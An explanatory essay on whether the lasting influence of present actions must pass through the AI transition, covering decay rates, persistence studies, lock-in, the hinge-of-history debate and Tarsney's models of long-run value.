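# The AI transition as a bottleneck for the influence of earlier actions

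## How the effects of actions fade with time

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. One difficulty for this view is that most effects of human actions fade over decades or centuries. A reply is that if artificial intelligence (AI) soon changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, and those changes determine much of what follows, then an action taken today could affect the far future by altering the conditions under which the transition happens. The transition would act as a bottleneck, with some effects of earlier actions lasting beyond it and the rest ending there.

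In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley base their case for longtermism on the observation that an astronomical number of people could live in the future and the moral claim that a benefit or harm matters equally whenever it happens. Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that even a civilisation that never left Earth could survive some 500 million years before a brighter Sun made the planet too hot. Over that time, a small improvement could outweigh almost anything achievable this decade, provided it lasts.

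### Two senses of "washing out"

Critics often object that long-run effects "wash out". The phrase covers two claims, which need different answers.

The effects of an action can fade, meaning that the difference it made to the world disappears with time. The essay *Visualizations of the significance - persistence - contingency framework* gives the example of Oslo, which can pay for flu vaccines for all its citizens or spend the same sum on snow sculptures in the parks. One choice probably matters more than the other, but both are likely to matter only for that winter. By the next winter, the city is in roughly the same state as it would have been without either.

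The other is cancelling, in which possible good and bad long-run effects offset each other once each is weighted by its probability. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, gives the example of driving down a road. The driver might crash into the person who would otherwise have founded a world government, or into her chief opponent. Either accident could change history, but beforehand there is little reason to think one more likely than the other, so the drive's expected long-run effect is close to zero.

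An effect can have one of these problems, fading or cancelling, without the other. Thorstad argues that Rome's sack of Carthage shaped the present, yet even with hindsight it is very hard to say whether for good or ill. The flu vaccines, by contrast, have a clear benefit that soon ends. A way of making effects last would therefore solve the problem of fading but make cancelling a more pressing one, since mistakes would last too.

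Writers do not all use "washing out" in the same way. Thorstad reserves it for cancelling and uses "rapid diminution" for cases in which the probability of a long-run impact falls quickly as the size of the impact grows. The main argument for rapid diminution is that most effects do not persist. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models an altruist whose signals about an intervention's value get noisier the further ahead the altruist looks. This is a loss of predictability, so it is closer to cancelling. The two problems can also occur together. Tarsney points out that people may fail to make lasting differences because they cannot tell which differences would last.

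### Decay rates and half-lives

The decay rate of an action's effect is the chance per year that something wipes out the difference the action made. If that chance is a constant *d*, the probability that the difference remains after *t* years is (1 − *d*)^*t*. The half-life is the time this probability takes to fall to one half. For small rates it is about 0.69 divided by *d*, so a decay rate of 1 percent a year gives a half-life of about 69 years.

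| Decay rate per year | Half-life | Chance the difference stands after 100 years | Chance after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | about 1 in 38,000 | practically zero |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

If the difference an action makes has a constant 1 percent chance of disappearing each year, it lasts 100 years on average, and this average is almost the same whether civilisation lasts a thousand years or 500 million. If each year counts about the same, the long future that motivates longtermism adds almost nothing to the action's value. Tarsney compares the possibility of losing persistence to a discount rate on long-run value. The case for longtermism depends on this rate being very low. For an even chance of lasting a million years, a difference must face a yearly risk of less than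 one in a million.

A difference can also end without anyone reversing the change. Suppose a country passes a reform in 2030 that it would otherwise have passed in 2040. Even if the law stands for five centuries, the campaigners who won in 2030 made only a ten-year difference. Their effect is limited by complement persistence, which is how long the world would have stayed without the change if nobody had acted to bring it about. Tarsney lists it as one of four things a project of this kind needs, along with the importance of the change, a real chance of achieving it, and the persistence of the change itself.

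Tarsney uses the term "nullifying event" for an event after which it no longer matters whether the earlier action succeeded. Repeal of the reform is one such event, and its independent adoption in the world where the campaign failed is another. Their yearly probabilities roughly add. If a reform has a 0.4 percent risk of repeal each year, the law has a half-life of about 173 years. If there was also a 0.6 percent chance each year that it would have been adopted anyway, the campaign's difference decays at about 1 percent a year and has a half-life of about 69 years. Tarsney's formula for the expected value of long-run projects includes a combined rate of this kind.

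### Evidence on how long effects last

Studies of close votes come nearest to measuring directly how long an action's effects last. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), tracked more than 800 state policies put to close referendums in the United States since 1900. Proposals that narrowly won and narrowly lost should be similar in other respects, so the losers show what would have happened to the winners had they failed. A century later, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force. So were just under 40 percent of the narrow losers, most of which had passed within a few decades of failing. Winning the vote therefore raised the chance that a policy was in force a century later by about 40 percentage points, half of what the winners alone would suggest.

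Freitas-Groff estimates that a referendum's effect on whether a law is in force has a half-life of about 50 years. On these rounded figures, the effect decayed at about 1.4 percent a year over the first half-century and at less than half a percent a year over the second. The explanation that best fits the data is that people stop paying attention to an issue after the referendum, so the result tends to stand whether the proposal passed or failed. The effect lasts longer than many campaigners had assumed, but a law can stay in force long after it has stopped affecting anyone.

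For longer spans, the evidence comes from persistence studies, a branch of economic history that relates events in the distant past to much later conditions in the same places or among descendants of the same people. *Persistence* (Sevilla 2021) re-examined seven of these studies, including work on the African slave trade and present-day mistrust, ancestral use of the plough and women's employment, and the medieval Church and individualism. It pooled their results in standard deviations, a measure of how far cases spread around their average. Places one standard deviation apart in their exposure to the historical event should differ today by about 0.28 standard deviations in the outcome based on the correlations, and by about 0.11 based on estimates meant to isolate cause and effect.

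Both numbers describe effects that economists have managed to detect, so they are a poor guide to the lasting effects of an ordinary event. Sevilla calls the pooling naive. The seven papers were ones that MacAskill was considering citing in a book, and Sevilla's full review selected the results from each that had best withstood criticism. The causal figure also depends almost entirely on two precise estimates, one about the slave trade and trust, the other about medieval Italian city-states and medals for resisting fascism in the 1940s.

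The seven studies are no guide to decay rates. Sevilla found no obvious relation between the length of time covered and the size of the effect, and left open whether effects shrink, hold steady or grow. One case fits a constant decay rate badly. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth linked violence against Jews in German towns around 1350 to antisemitic violence in the same towns in the 1920s, but the link to the Hep Hep riots of the 1800s, a century closer to the original events, is very weak. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the persistent attitude surfaces only under certain conditions, an explanation that Sevilla found unpersuasive but could not rule out. Otherwise, part of the later correlation is a coincidence.

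Later work has made it seem more likely that some findings of long-lasting effects are due to chance. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so 250 towns provide much less information than 250 unrelated cases would. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated pairs of unrelated variables with realistic geographical patterns. A standard analysis produced a t-statistic above 2, usually taken as evidence of a real relationship, in 38 percent of the simulations rather than the expected 5 percent or so. When they corrected for this problem in 30 persistence studies from leading journals, two results remained significant at the 5 percent level and two more at the 10 percent level. Conley and Kelly stress that the other effects may still exist, but the data are too weak to distinguish large legacies from trivial ones.

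Economists disagree about how much is left. Voth (2020), in a survey also titled *Persistence*, considered earlier criticism of this kind and concluded that persistence is real and that researchers should study when it breaks down. Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Colonial Persistence*, find that many colonial interventions have measurable effects today, while many others failed to persist or led to reversals. One of their examples of persistence is colonial Ghana, where towns grew along the railway lines and the effect on urbanisation outlasted the railways. They explain that firms and workers go where others already are, so a temporary push can permanently move a region onto a different path.

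Thorstad's main examples, by contrast, are of effects that faded. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least affected areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. The railways may have had more lasting effects because they created new reasons to live in a place, whereas the bombing killed people and destroyed buildings without removing the existing reasons. If that is right, the size of a shock is a poor predictor of how long its effects will last.

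The bombing studies compare areas within a country, so they cannot detect effects on the country as a whole. Thorstad grants that the atomic bombings ended a major war and does not claim that they had no long-term effects. Thorstad has three doubts about the positive findings: they are contested, there are few of them, and most concern events whose immediate effects were comparable in importance to their long-term ones. The last doubt matters most for longtermism, which needs actions whose distant effects far exceed their near ones. The slave trade, for example, enslaved and killed millions of people, so even if it also lowered trust for centuries, that is no evidence that a modest action can do anything similar.

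### Transformative AI and lock-in

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser illustrates the scale of this change with six measures of human empowerment and well-being, which changed much more after the industrial revolution than during the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for particular advances in AI to cause change on that scale. The definition is hard to apply in advance because it specifies effects on society rather than what an AI system must be able to do.

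The AI transition is the years or decades in which transformative AI arrives and society reorganises around it. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Society has not yet changed as much as it did during the industrial revolution.

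Lock-in is a moment after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. This definition follows one by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls the best available. Society can keep changing after lock-in. Suppose either the United States or China might come to dominate the world, and one of them does. Its form of government could go on changing for centuries, and the outcome of the contest could still narrow what happens in the long run. There is no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of lasting influence, because the definition depends on how much uncertainty disappears.

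Lock-in would change how complement persistence limits an action's effect. Bringing a reform forward by ten years normally makes a difference for only those ten years. But if lock-in happens during that time and fixes whichever law is then in force, the difference becomes permanent.

An effect may well last until the AI transition, since one with a half-life of 50 years has about a 75% chance of lasting another 20. What happens to it afterwards is much less certain, because decay rates measured in the past may no longer hold. Those rates all come from societies in which rulers died, each generation chose some of its values afresh, and new inventions disrupted old arrangements. MacAskill argues that past upheaval is weak evidence of future upheaval, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot. He also argues that much of this upheaval could end if technologies let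 people or institutions keep their goals indefinitely.

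## The claim that lasting influence must pass through the transition

If the upheaval that wipes out most effects is coming to an end, the state of the world when it ends could last a very long time. Some longtermists conclude that present actions matter for the distant future mainly by way of the AI transition. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Ordinary effects fade, and few last more than some centuries.
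2. The transition will come before many effects of present actions have faded.
3. Conditions at the transition shape what follows it.
4. What follows fades far more slowly than effects do today.
5. So present actions matter for the long run mainly through the conditions they leave at the transition.

### What the premises need

The conclusion holds only if the effects of nearly everything people do fade, because an effect that would last anyway does not depend on the transition. The effects of most policies probably do fade, judging by the half-life of about 50 years that Freitas-Groff estimated for referendums. Human extinction is the usual exception, but it might not leave this part of the cosmos empty. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If no species did,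 MacAskill sees about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle the region. On those figures, the chance of it staying empty is only about a quarter. Even so, someone who prevented human extinction in 2030 would change who occupies the far future, and could do so without altering anything about AI.

Whether the premise about timing holds depends on how long the effect tends to last. In August 2025 Forethought reported forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, by 2045 and a 90 percent chance by 2100. AGI and transformative AI are different ideas, but the dates are a rough guide. An effect that begins in 2026 with a half-life of 50 years will probably last until 2045 and has a better than one in three chance of lasting until 2100. If its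 half-life is five years, it has about a 7 percent chance of lasting until 2045.

Conditions at the transition can shape what follows only if the outcome is still open and depends on something that people can leave behind. The size of the change is not evidence of this. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) points out that electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, but it is hard to imagine what anyone could have done early in their development that would have had lasting and foreseeably good results. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to go well for people today would have had little idea where to start. In Garfinkel's sense, leverage requires an outcome that is still undecided, that will last once settled, and whose long-run value someone can judge beforehand.

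Fading will slow down only if people gain a way to hold things fixed, such as AI systems that enforce a constitution indefinitely, and choose to use it. This must also happen soon after the transition. If lock-in comes a century after the transition, and effects keep fading with a half-life of 50 years until then, only a quarter of them will be left.

Even if all four premises are true, the significance of the conclusion depends on what counts as a "condition". In a broad sense, the conditions at the transition include everything about the world at that time, such as its laws, its religions and the people alive. The conclusion is then trivial, because an action in 2026 can affect the year 2500 only by changing something in the years between, and this is true of any date in that period. The conclusion is substantial if "conditions" has a narrower sense and covers only what affects how people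 develop, deploy and govern AI, but it then needs the further premise that differences with no bearing on AI will disappear or will not matter.

Suppose that a campaign keeps a regional language alive, and that people still speak it in 2060. The language's survival has no effect on how anyone builds or governs AI. If people still speak it in 2500 only because of the campaign, the campaign has had a lasting influence that the narrow claim leaves out.

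Some longtermists take a fairly broad view of what the transition involves. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges effective altruists to help make the transition to a post-AGI society go well, and its list of neglected work includes AI welfare, the concentration of power among humans, and the governance of space. Counting more things as part of how the transition goes makes it easier to defend the claim that lasting influence must pass through it, but the claim then rules out less.

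### Three strengths of the claim

The narrow reading of the claim has stronger and weaker versions, and the differences between them matter most for projects unrelated to AI.

| Share of long-run influence that runs through how the transition goes | What would make the claim false | What follows for a project with no bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | A single other route with a predictable long-run effect | It has no long-run value in expectation, however well it succeeds |
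| Most of it | Other routes that together matter at least as much | It may have long-run value, but usually less than a comparable project on AI |
| An important part, with other routes also important | No one being able to influence the transition in a lasting way | Its long-run value depends on the case |

Anyone who believes that all influence runs through the transition must expect a very sharp break. *The future will be weirder than that* illustrates this outlook in its criticism of animal advocates who plan for the effects of transformative AI on factory farming. It argues that either AI progress will slow down or stop, or superintelligent AI will make the world radically strange, with digital minds and self-replicating space probes. It considers a future in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists implausible. If that is right, a ban on cages that campaigners win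 in 2027 will eventually have no farms to apply to if transformative AI arrives. The campaign could still have a lasting influence, because the attitudes to animals that it spread might outlast the farms.

An estimate in the Forethought essay fits the weaker versions of the claim better. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control from humanity. The figure is a personal judgement, not the result of a calculation. If it is roughly right and the transition happens this century, about two-thirds of the variance will remain afterwards, so the transition will not have settled everything. Most of *our* influence could still run through the transition, because people alive today may be unable to affect what remains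 open.

There may also be more than one transition. According to Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?*, people who focus only on AGI are implicitly betting that AI will change the world little until extremely advanced agents appear. If other kinds of AI transform society before then, there will be several transitions, and the outcome of each will set the conditions for the next. A project could then have a large effect on an early transition but hardly any on the arrival of AGI.

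### The exchange of February 2021

The strongest version of the claim, and several reasons to doubt it, appear in an exchange from Cotra's *AMA* (2021), an online question session with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. On 2 February, Michael Aird, a longtermist, asked whether work done before transformative AI could predictably affect the world afterwards, other than by changing how the transition went. He supposed that transformative AI arrived in 2050 and that the transition was more or less over by 2060, and asked whether work to improve how institutions make decisions could still be useful after 2060, apart from reducing earlier risks and helping the transition go better.

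Aird suspected that some effective altruists assumed the expected value of a present action comes entirely from its effects before transformative AI and on the development and deployment of that AI. Aird suggested two possible reasons for this assumption. We might be unable to predict any other effects, or those effects might not matter because the transition would leave the world so shaken up. The first reason concerns cancelling and the second concerns fading. Evidence that old institutions can survive an upheaval would resolve the worry about fading, but it wouldn't show that anyone can predict whether their survival is good.

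Aird doubted that the assumption followed from the definition of transformative AI, which compares AI's effects to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Many countries, religions, ideologies and political systems existed before the Industrial Revolution and lasted for decades or centuries after it. People who pushed for democracy or the abolition of slavery before the revolution affected the world that came after it. Those effects were probably predictably good, and they did not come only from changing how industrialisation happened. Aird conceded that knowing when and where the revolution was coming would have been extremely useful to the campaigners, since they could then have concentrated on the countries about to become powerful.

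The analogy has limits. These reforms have lasted about two centuries, which shows that effects can outlive a transition but is little evidence that they can last for thousands of years. Aird also picked the examples knowing how they had turned out, and many other causes of the time have left no trace. The British campaign against the slave trade took off in the late 1780s, when industrialisation was already under way, so it may be partly a product of the transition it is supposed to have outlasted.

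Still, the analogy counts against the view that all influence passes through the transition, especially when combined with Garfinkel's example of an Englishman in 1780. The Englishman could have done little to steer industry towards a better long-run outcome, but within a few years he could have joined the campaign against the slave trade. His more promising way to influence the industrial world seems to have had little to do with its technology.

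Cotra replied the same day, calling the answer a first intuition. In Cotra's view, the most compelling reason to expect an impact to last predictably for more than several hundred years was the possibility of lock-in, through technology that passes on values more stably than anything available now. One example was a space probe carrying instructions for creating digital life that we would value, with error correction to prevent drift. Cotra thought many people might act as if they could not affect anything after transformative AI because they expected lock-in technology to follow very soon after it. Transformative AI would probably speed up the research needed to build such technology.

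The Industrial Revolution may be a poor guide to the AI transition because no technology arrived soon after it that could stop values from changing, so each generation went on revising what it had inherited. Rapid lock-in would instead preserve whatever values and institutions prevailed at the time, including those unrelated to how AI was built. It would therefore set a deadline for influencing the future, but this does not imply that changing the course of AI is the only way to have influence before then. That conclusion also requires assuming that the transition erases all other influences first.

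Aird replied on 3 February, broadly agreeing with Cotra but objecting to how others simplified the argument. People seemed to treat "most compelling reason" as "only reason", and a substantial chance that lock-in technology would follow soon after transformative AI as a near certainty. They also overlooked the possibility that actions could use another route to influence lock-in events after the transition, such as long-lasting changes to political systems. Aird's impression was that a few thought leaders had examined the question, and that others had picked up a simplified conclusion without noticing that there was a question.

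Aird nevertheless thought that longtermists should put more resources into lock-in events before or around the transition than into other ways of influencing what comes later. This amounts to the view that most lasting influence passes through the transition, and the exchange supports that view better than the stronger claim that all of it must. Lock-in could also happen later, which is a reason to keep some other projects going, but their effects would have to survive for longer before anything could make them permanent.

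### Whether this is the most influential time in history

The argument about the transition resembles the claim that we live at the most influential time in history. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present the "hinge of history". In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) remarked that longtermists often also hold this view, although longtermism does not imply it. MacAskill had the impression that many longtermist acquaintances thought it more than 30 percent likely.

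MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, measures how influential a time is by the expected good a person could do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. The practical issue is whether altruists should spend now or save. At a real return of 5 percent a year, a fund grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so the case for waiting is strong unless present opportunities are exceptional.

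The argument about the transition concerns which effects of a present action will last, and it could be sound even if the most influential people have yet to live. If lock-in came in 2150, the people alive then would have far more direct influence than anyone today, and people today would matter mainly by affecting what their successors want and have to work with. MacAskill notes in a footnote that times before lock-in could still be very influential if people then could prevent extinction or shape the values of those alive at lock-in. Conversely, ours could be the most influential time without any lock-in, if extinction risk is unusually high this century, people can reduce it, and it later falls.

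Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, argues that MacAskill's measure deals poorly with this indirect influence. Earlier people can affect later people but not the other way round, so it is surprising that influence could grow over time. It can on MacAskill's measure because he leaves out investment, which may include anything people achieve by changing the opportunities, abilities and goals of later people. The boundary between investment and direct spending is also unclear. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, but apparently counts lasting changes to a society's values as direct spending. Work to improve values before the transition could count as either, so knowing whether we live at the hinge of history would help little in judging the value of that work.

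The two claims are linked in one way. If lock-in comes within decades and a vast civilisation follows, the people living around that time will be among the most influential who ever live, so reasons to doubt that we are such people are also reasons to doubt that lock-in is near. MacAskill's main reason for doubt is the low base rate. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim that we are among them by a factor of 10 million, whereas a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance supplies a factor of about 3. MacAskill thinks it more likely that the reasoning behind the claim contains a mistake.

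Mogensen replies that nobody knows how many people will come, and that the base rate should be an average over the possible numbers. Small numbers raise this average greatly. A 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last is enough to raise the base rate to at least one in 77,000. This supports the view that our time is influential because extinction is a serious danger. It gives much less support to the idea that lock-in is near, because the increase comes almost entirely from futures in which there is no long-lived civilisation to influence.

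A better reply is that people alive today are not a random sample of everyone who will ever live. They belong to a small civilisation on a single planet, and their economy is growing too fast to continue for long. MacAskill calculates that growth of 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He accepts that such facts make it plausible that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years.

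The effects of most present actions would fade before a lock-in that came a few thousand years from now. An effect with a half-life of 50 years has about a one in a million chance of lasting 1,000 years, so lock-in would have to come within a century or two to preserve it. MacAskill has since become more sympathetic to the possibility of lock-in that early. His interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, about five years after the original article, has a section headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

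### Whether earlier generations could have said the same

In the third century BC, the adviser Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states, calling the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill uses this as an example of how people overrate the importance of events in their own time. Li Si was partly right, since Qin did unify China and imperial rule continued, with interruptions, for about two thousand years. But the Qin dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years of unification, and the conquest did not permanently settle China's future.

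Many generations have lived through conquests, revolutions or new religions, and some of their members could have argued that lasting influence had to pass through the upheaval of their day. If they were wrong, we may be making the same mistake. The case of Britain in 1780 helps show where the mistake lies. Ordinary effects faded as they do now, industrialisation was close, and conditions at the time plausibly affected which countries grew rich and powerful. But the premise that influence would fade more slowly afterwards was false, because the usual sources of upheaval continued.

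So the historical record bears mainly on whether fading will slow this time. Garfinkel thinks the record is discouraging because, apart from the major religions, there are few examples of lock-in lasting even hundreds of years. In 2018 Garfinkel thought it unlikely that anyone would soon make truly irreversible decisions about AI, even if progress was quick. The reply is that people now can point to technologies that might bring lock-in, whereas people in 1780 had no particular reason to expect fading to slow. The strength of that reply depends on whether the technologies would work, and we can't learn that from history.

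How much weight the historical record deserves also depends on which past events are comparable to the AI transition. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has not happened in *n* earlier trials, the chance that it will happen in the next one is 1 in *n* + 2. With 100 political upheavals as the comparison, the chance that the next one brings permanent lock-in is about 1 percent. With only the agricultural and industrial revolutions, it is 25 percent. The formula ignores everything specific to AI, so neither number is a forecast, but the difference shows that two cases without lock-in are weak evidence against it.

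History also suggests a case for waiting. MacAskill describes a well-educated European in 1600 who believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was part of the natural order. With a few possible exceptions, such as shaping religious institutions, that person would have done better to pass resources on to us than to spend them on trying to improve the long-run future. By the same reasoning, we should pass ours on to wiser successors. Mogensen objects that the argument mostly compares the past with the present and does little to show that influence grew from one earlier period to the next. Waiting also helps only if our successors can still act, and they may be unable to if lock-in comes first.

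Earlier generations may have been right that their upheavals mattered, even if they were wrong to think they were the last. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill considers the founders of the United States, whose constitution has helped liberal values persist, in modified but recognisable form, for over 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and AI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have steered the distant future in a direction they would have preferred. They knew nothing about AI, and their influence has already had to survive industrialisation and a civil war. If more upheavals follow the AI transition, the effects of present actions will have to survive those too.

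## A model of influence before, through and after the transition

How much a present action matters in the distant future depends on two opposing trends. Its effects become less likely to survive as time passes, but there may be more and more for them to affect. Tarsney's two models of these trends both assume that the chance of survival falls at a constant rate, so neither represents the AI transition. But they show how much an action's long-term influence depends on that rate, and most of their parts would also work in a model where the rate changes.

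### Tarsney's cubic growth model

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health in poor countries, which should produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, where one QALY is a year of healthy life). The other is work to prevent the end of civilisation, such as research on new pathogens. He calls 10,000 QALYs one "valon", so the work on survival is the better choice if its expected value is more than one valon. In the cubic growth model, that expected value is

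*p* × ∫ [*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ × *n*(*t*)] × *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*

The integral adds up the value of every year from 3022, where he puts the start of the far future, until the last stars burn out about 100 trillion years later.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Increase in the chance that civilisation exists in 3022 | 2 in 100 trillion |
| *v*ₑ | Value per year of civilisation on Earth | 600,000 valons |
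| *v*ₛ | Value per year of civilisation around each settled star | 30,000 valons, or 300 million happy people |
| *n*(*t*) | Number of stars settled after *t* years | Grows with the volume of a sphere whose edge moves at a tenth of the speed of light |
| *e*^(−*rt*) | Chance that no nullifying event has happened after *t* years | Depends on *r*, the number of such events expected per year |

Tarsney deliberately sets *p* low. He assumes that if humanity devoted all its working hours for a thousand years to its own survival, it could raise its chances by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of those hours, so he credits it with two trillionths of that percentage point. Other estimates he cites imply values up to several million times higher.

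The model is "cubic" because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so doubling the time since settlement began gives eight times as many stars. Growth slows after about 1.3 million years, when settlers reach the edge of the Milky Way and stars become much sparser.

The factor *e*^(−*rt*) is the continuous version of (1 − *d*)^*t*, which describes decay at a constant rate. In this example, a nullifying event could be a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation, or the rise of a new civilisation in a region that would otherwise have been empty.

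Tarsney holds *r* constant partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring longtermism. He considers it speculative that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and that risk will later fall, though many people believe this. Settling space would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes but offer little protection from engineered pathogens or superintelligent AI, which are probably greater dangers. New technologies may also bring new risks, as they did over the past century. And if there is a dangerous period, it may well be over by 3022, when the integral begins. A transition in this century would also happen before then, so anything it did to an action's effects would be part of *p*.

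### How low the rate must be

Tarsney calculates the value of the work on survival for a range of rates rather than trying to estimate *r*. He is reasonably confident that *r* is below 1 percent a year, but sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 10^−20. He repeats the calculation in a "steady-state" model, in which humanity never settles other stars and each year on Earth is worth the same until the planet becomes too hot in 500 million years.

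| *r* per year | Average time to a nullifying event | Value in the cubic model (valons) | Value in the steady-state model (valons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.012 |

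In the cubic model, the work on survival beats public health if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, so that the difference it makes lasts more than about 7,400 years on average. In the steady-state model, *r* must be below about 0.000000012 a year, so that the difference lasts more than 80 million years on average. Tarsney considers this second threshold extremely demanding, since the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may be higher.

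The cubic model is so sensitive to the rate because a lower rate makes the difference last longer, and the extra years come when civilisation is larger. Across part of the range, the value is proportional to 1/*r*^4, so cutting the rate to a tenth makes the result 10,000 times larger, compared with only ten times in the steady-state model.

Less cautious inputs make the thresholds much easier to meet. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in 10 billion, and civilisation on Earth became 100 times as valuable as it is today, the work on survival would win in the steady-state model whenever the rate was below about 0.6 percent a year.

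These thresholds apply to the survival of civilisation, which is hard to reverse in either direction. Tarsney expects a higher *r* for reforms of institutions and values, because people can undo them, or achieve them later if the first attempt fails. The referendum effects that Freitas-Groff measured decayed at about 1.4 percent a year over the first half-century, roughly 100 times the cubic threshold. For a reform to have much value in the far future, its effects would have to start fading far more slowly at some point, and the AI transition is one candidate.

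### Uncertainty about the rate

Tarsney thinks relying on one best guess for *r* would be a mistake. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that humanity settles other stars and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance that *r* is one in a million. The cubic model gives 47 million valons for that case. Since its probability is one in a million, it adds 47 valons to the expected value, which is enough to make the work on survival the better choice even if everything else about the future is unfavourable.

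Uncertainty about a constant rate also makes it behave like a falling one. Suppose *r* has a 99 percent chance of being 1 percent a year and a 1 percent chance of being one in a million a year. At the higher rate, only about one difference in 23,000 would last 1,000 years. If a difference has lasted that long, the lower rate is therefore more than 99 percent likely to be the true one. Nearly all the expected value in the most distant years comes from the lowest rate that anyone takes seriously.

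This supports longtermism only for people who are willing to act on very small probabilities. Tarsney gets his highest figures by adding a one in a million chance that computers around each star run 10^25 happy simulated lives. Together with the small chances of settlement and a low *r*, this raises the minimum expected value to about 160 billion valons, nearly all of it from a scenario with a probability of one in a trillion. A reviewer suggested that the probability of such computers might be as small as 10^−1000, which would make their contribution negligible. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but admits that the choice of probability is partly subjective.

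Tarsney proposes measuring how far a decision depends on such long shots by removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and checking how large that probability must be to change the ranking. Removing outcomes with a total probability of about 10^−18 could be enough to make public health the better choice on pessimistic assumptions, while on optimistic ones it might take 10^−8 or more. Nobody has established how small a probability must be before people may ignore it, so he concludes that the case for longtermism survives but may depend on taking expected values to fanatical extremes.

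### Letting the rate change at the transition

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models human extinction with a standard formula for the chance of surviving a risk that changes over time. The risk is added up over all the years so far, and the chance of having survived is *e* raised to minus that total. Civilisation can last forever only if the total stays finite, so the yearly risk must keep falling towards zero. The same formula applies to the difference made by a reform. Any constant yearly risk of losing that difference will eventually erase it, but if the risk is very low, this may take millions of years.

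Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, considers a case in which the yearly risk of extinction drops once. It is about 0.22 percent for the next century, which adds up to a one in five chance, and 0.01 percent from then until the world ends in 10,000 years. Halving the risk for only the first five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours, compared with about 2.5 years if the risk stayed at 0.22 percent. When the risk drops, most of the value comes from a slightly better chance of reaching the safer period.

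The same report also varies how long an action keeps the risk down. In its main scenario with a dangerous period followed by a safe one, and with every year worth the same, an action becomes ten times as valuable if its effect lasts 50 years instead of 5. Extending the effect to 500 years only slightly more than doubles the value again, presumably because little risk is left to reduce once the dangerous period has ended. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions reduce risk for more than 50 years anyway, since politics and technology change and someone else may do something similar later.

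A reform faces a danger that survival does not, because civilisation may come through the transition safely while the reform disappears. A model of its influence therefore needs a separate term for what the transition destroys. Let *d*₁ be the decay rate before the transition, *T* the number of years until the transition, *q* the pass-through fraction (the share of the remaining effect that survives the transition) and *d*₂ the decay rate afterwards. For any time *t* after the transition, counted in years from the action, the surviving share of the original effect is

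*e*^(−*d*₁*T*) × *q* × *e*^(−*d*₂(*t* − *T*))

This three-stage formula is an illustration, not a published result. It treats the transition as a single moment and assumes that the action has its full effect at once.

One effect-year is a year of the effect at its original strength. Before the transition, the action produces (1 − *e*^(−*d*₁*T*)) / *d*₁ effect-years. Afterwards, the action produces *q* × *e*^(−*d*₁*T*) / *d*₂ effect-years if there is no limit on how long civilisation lasts.

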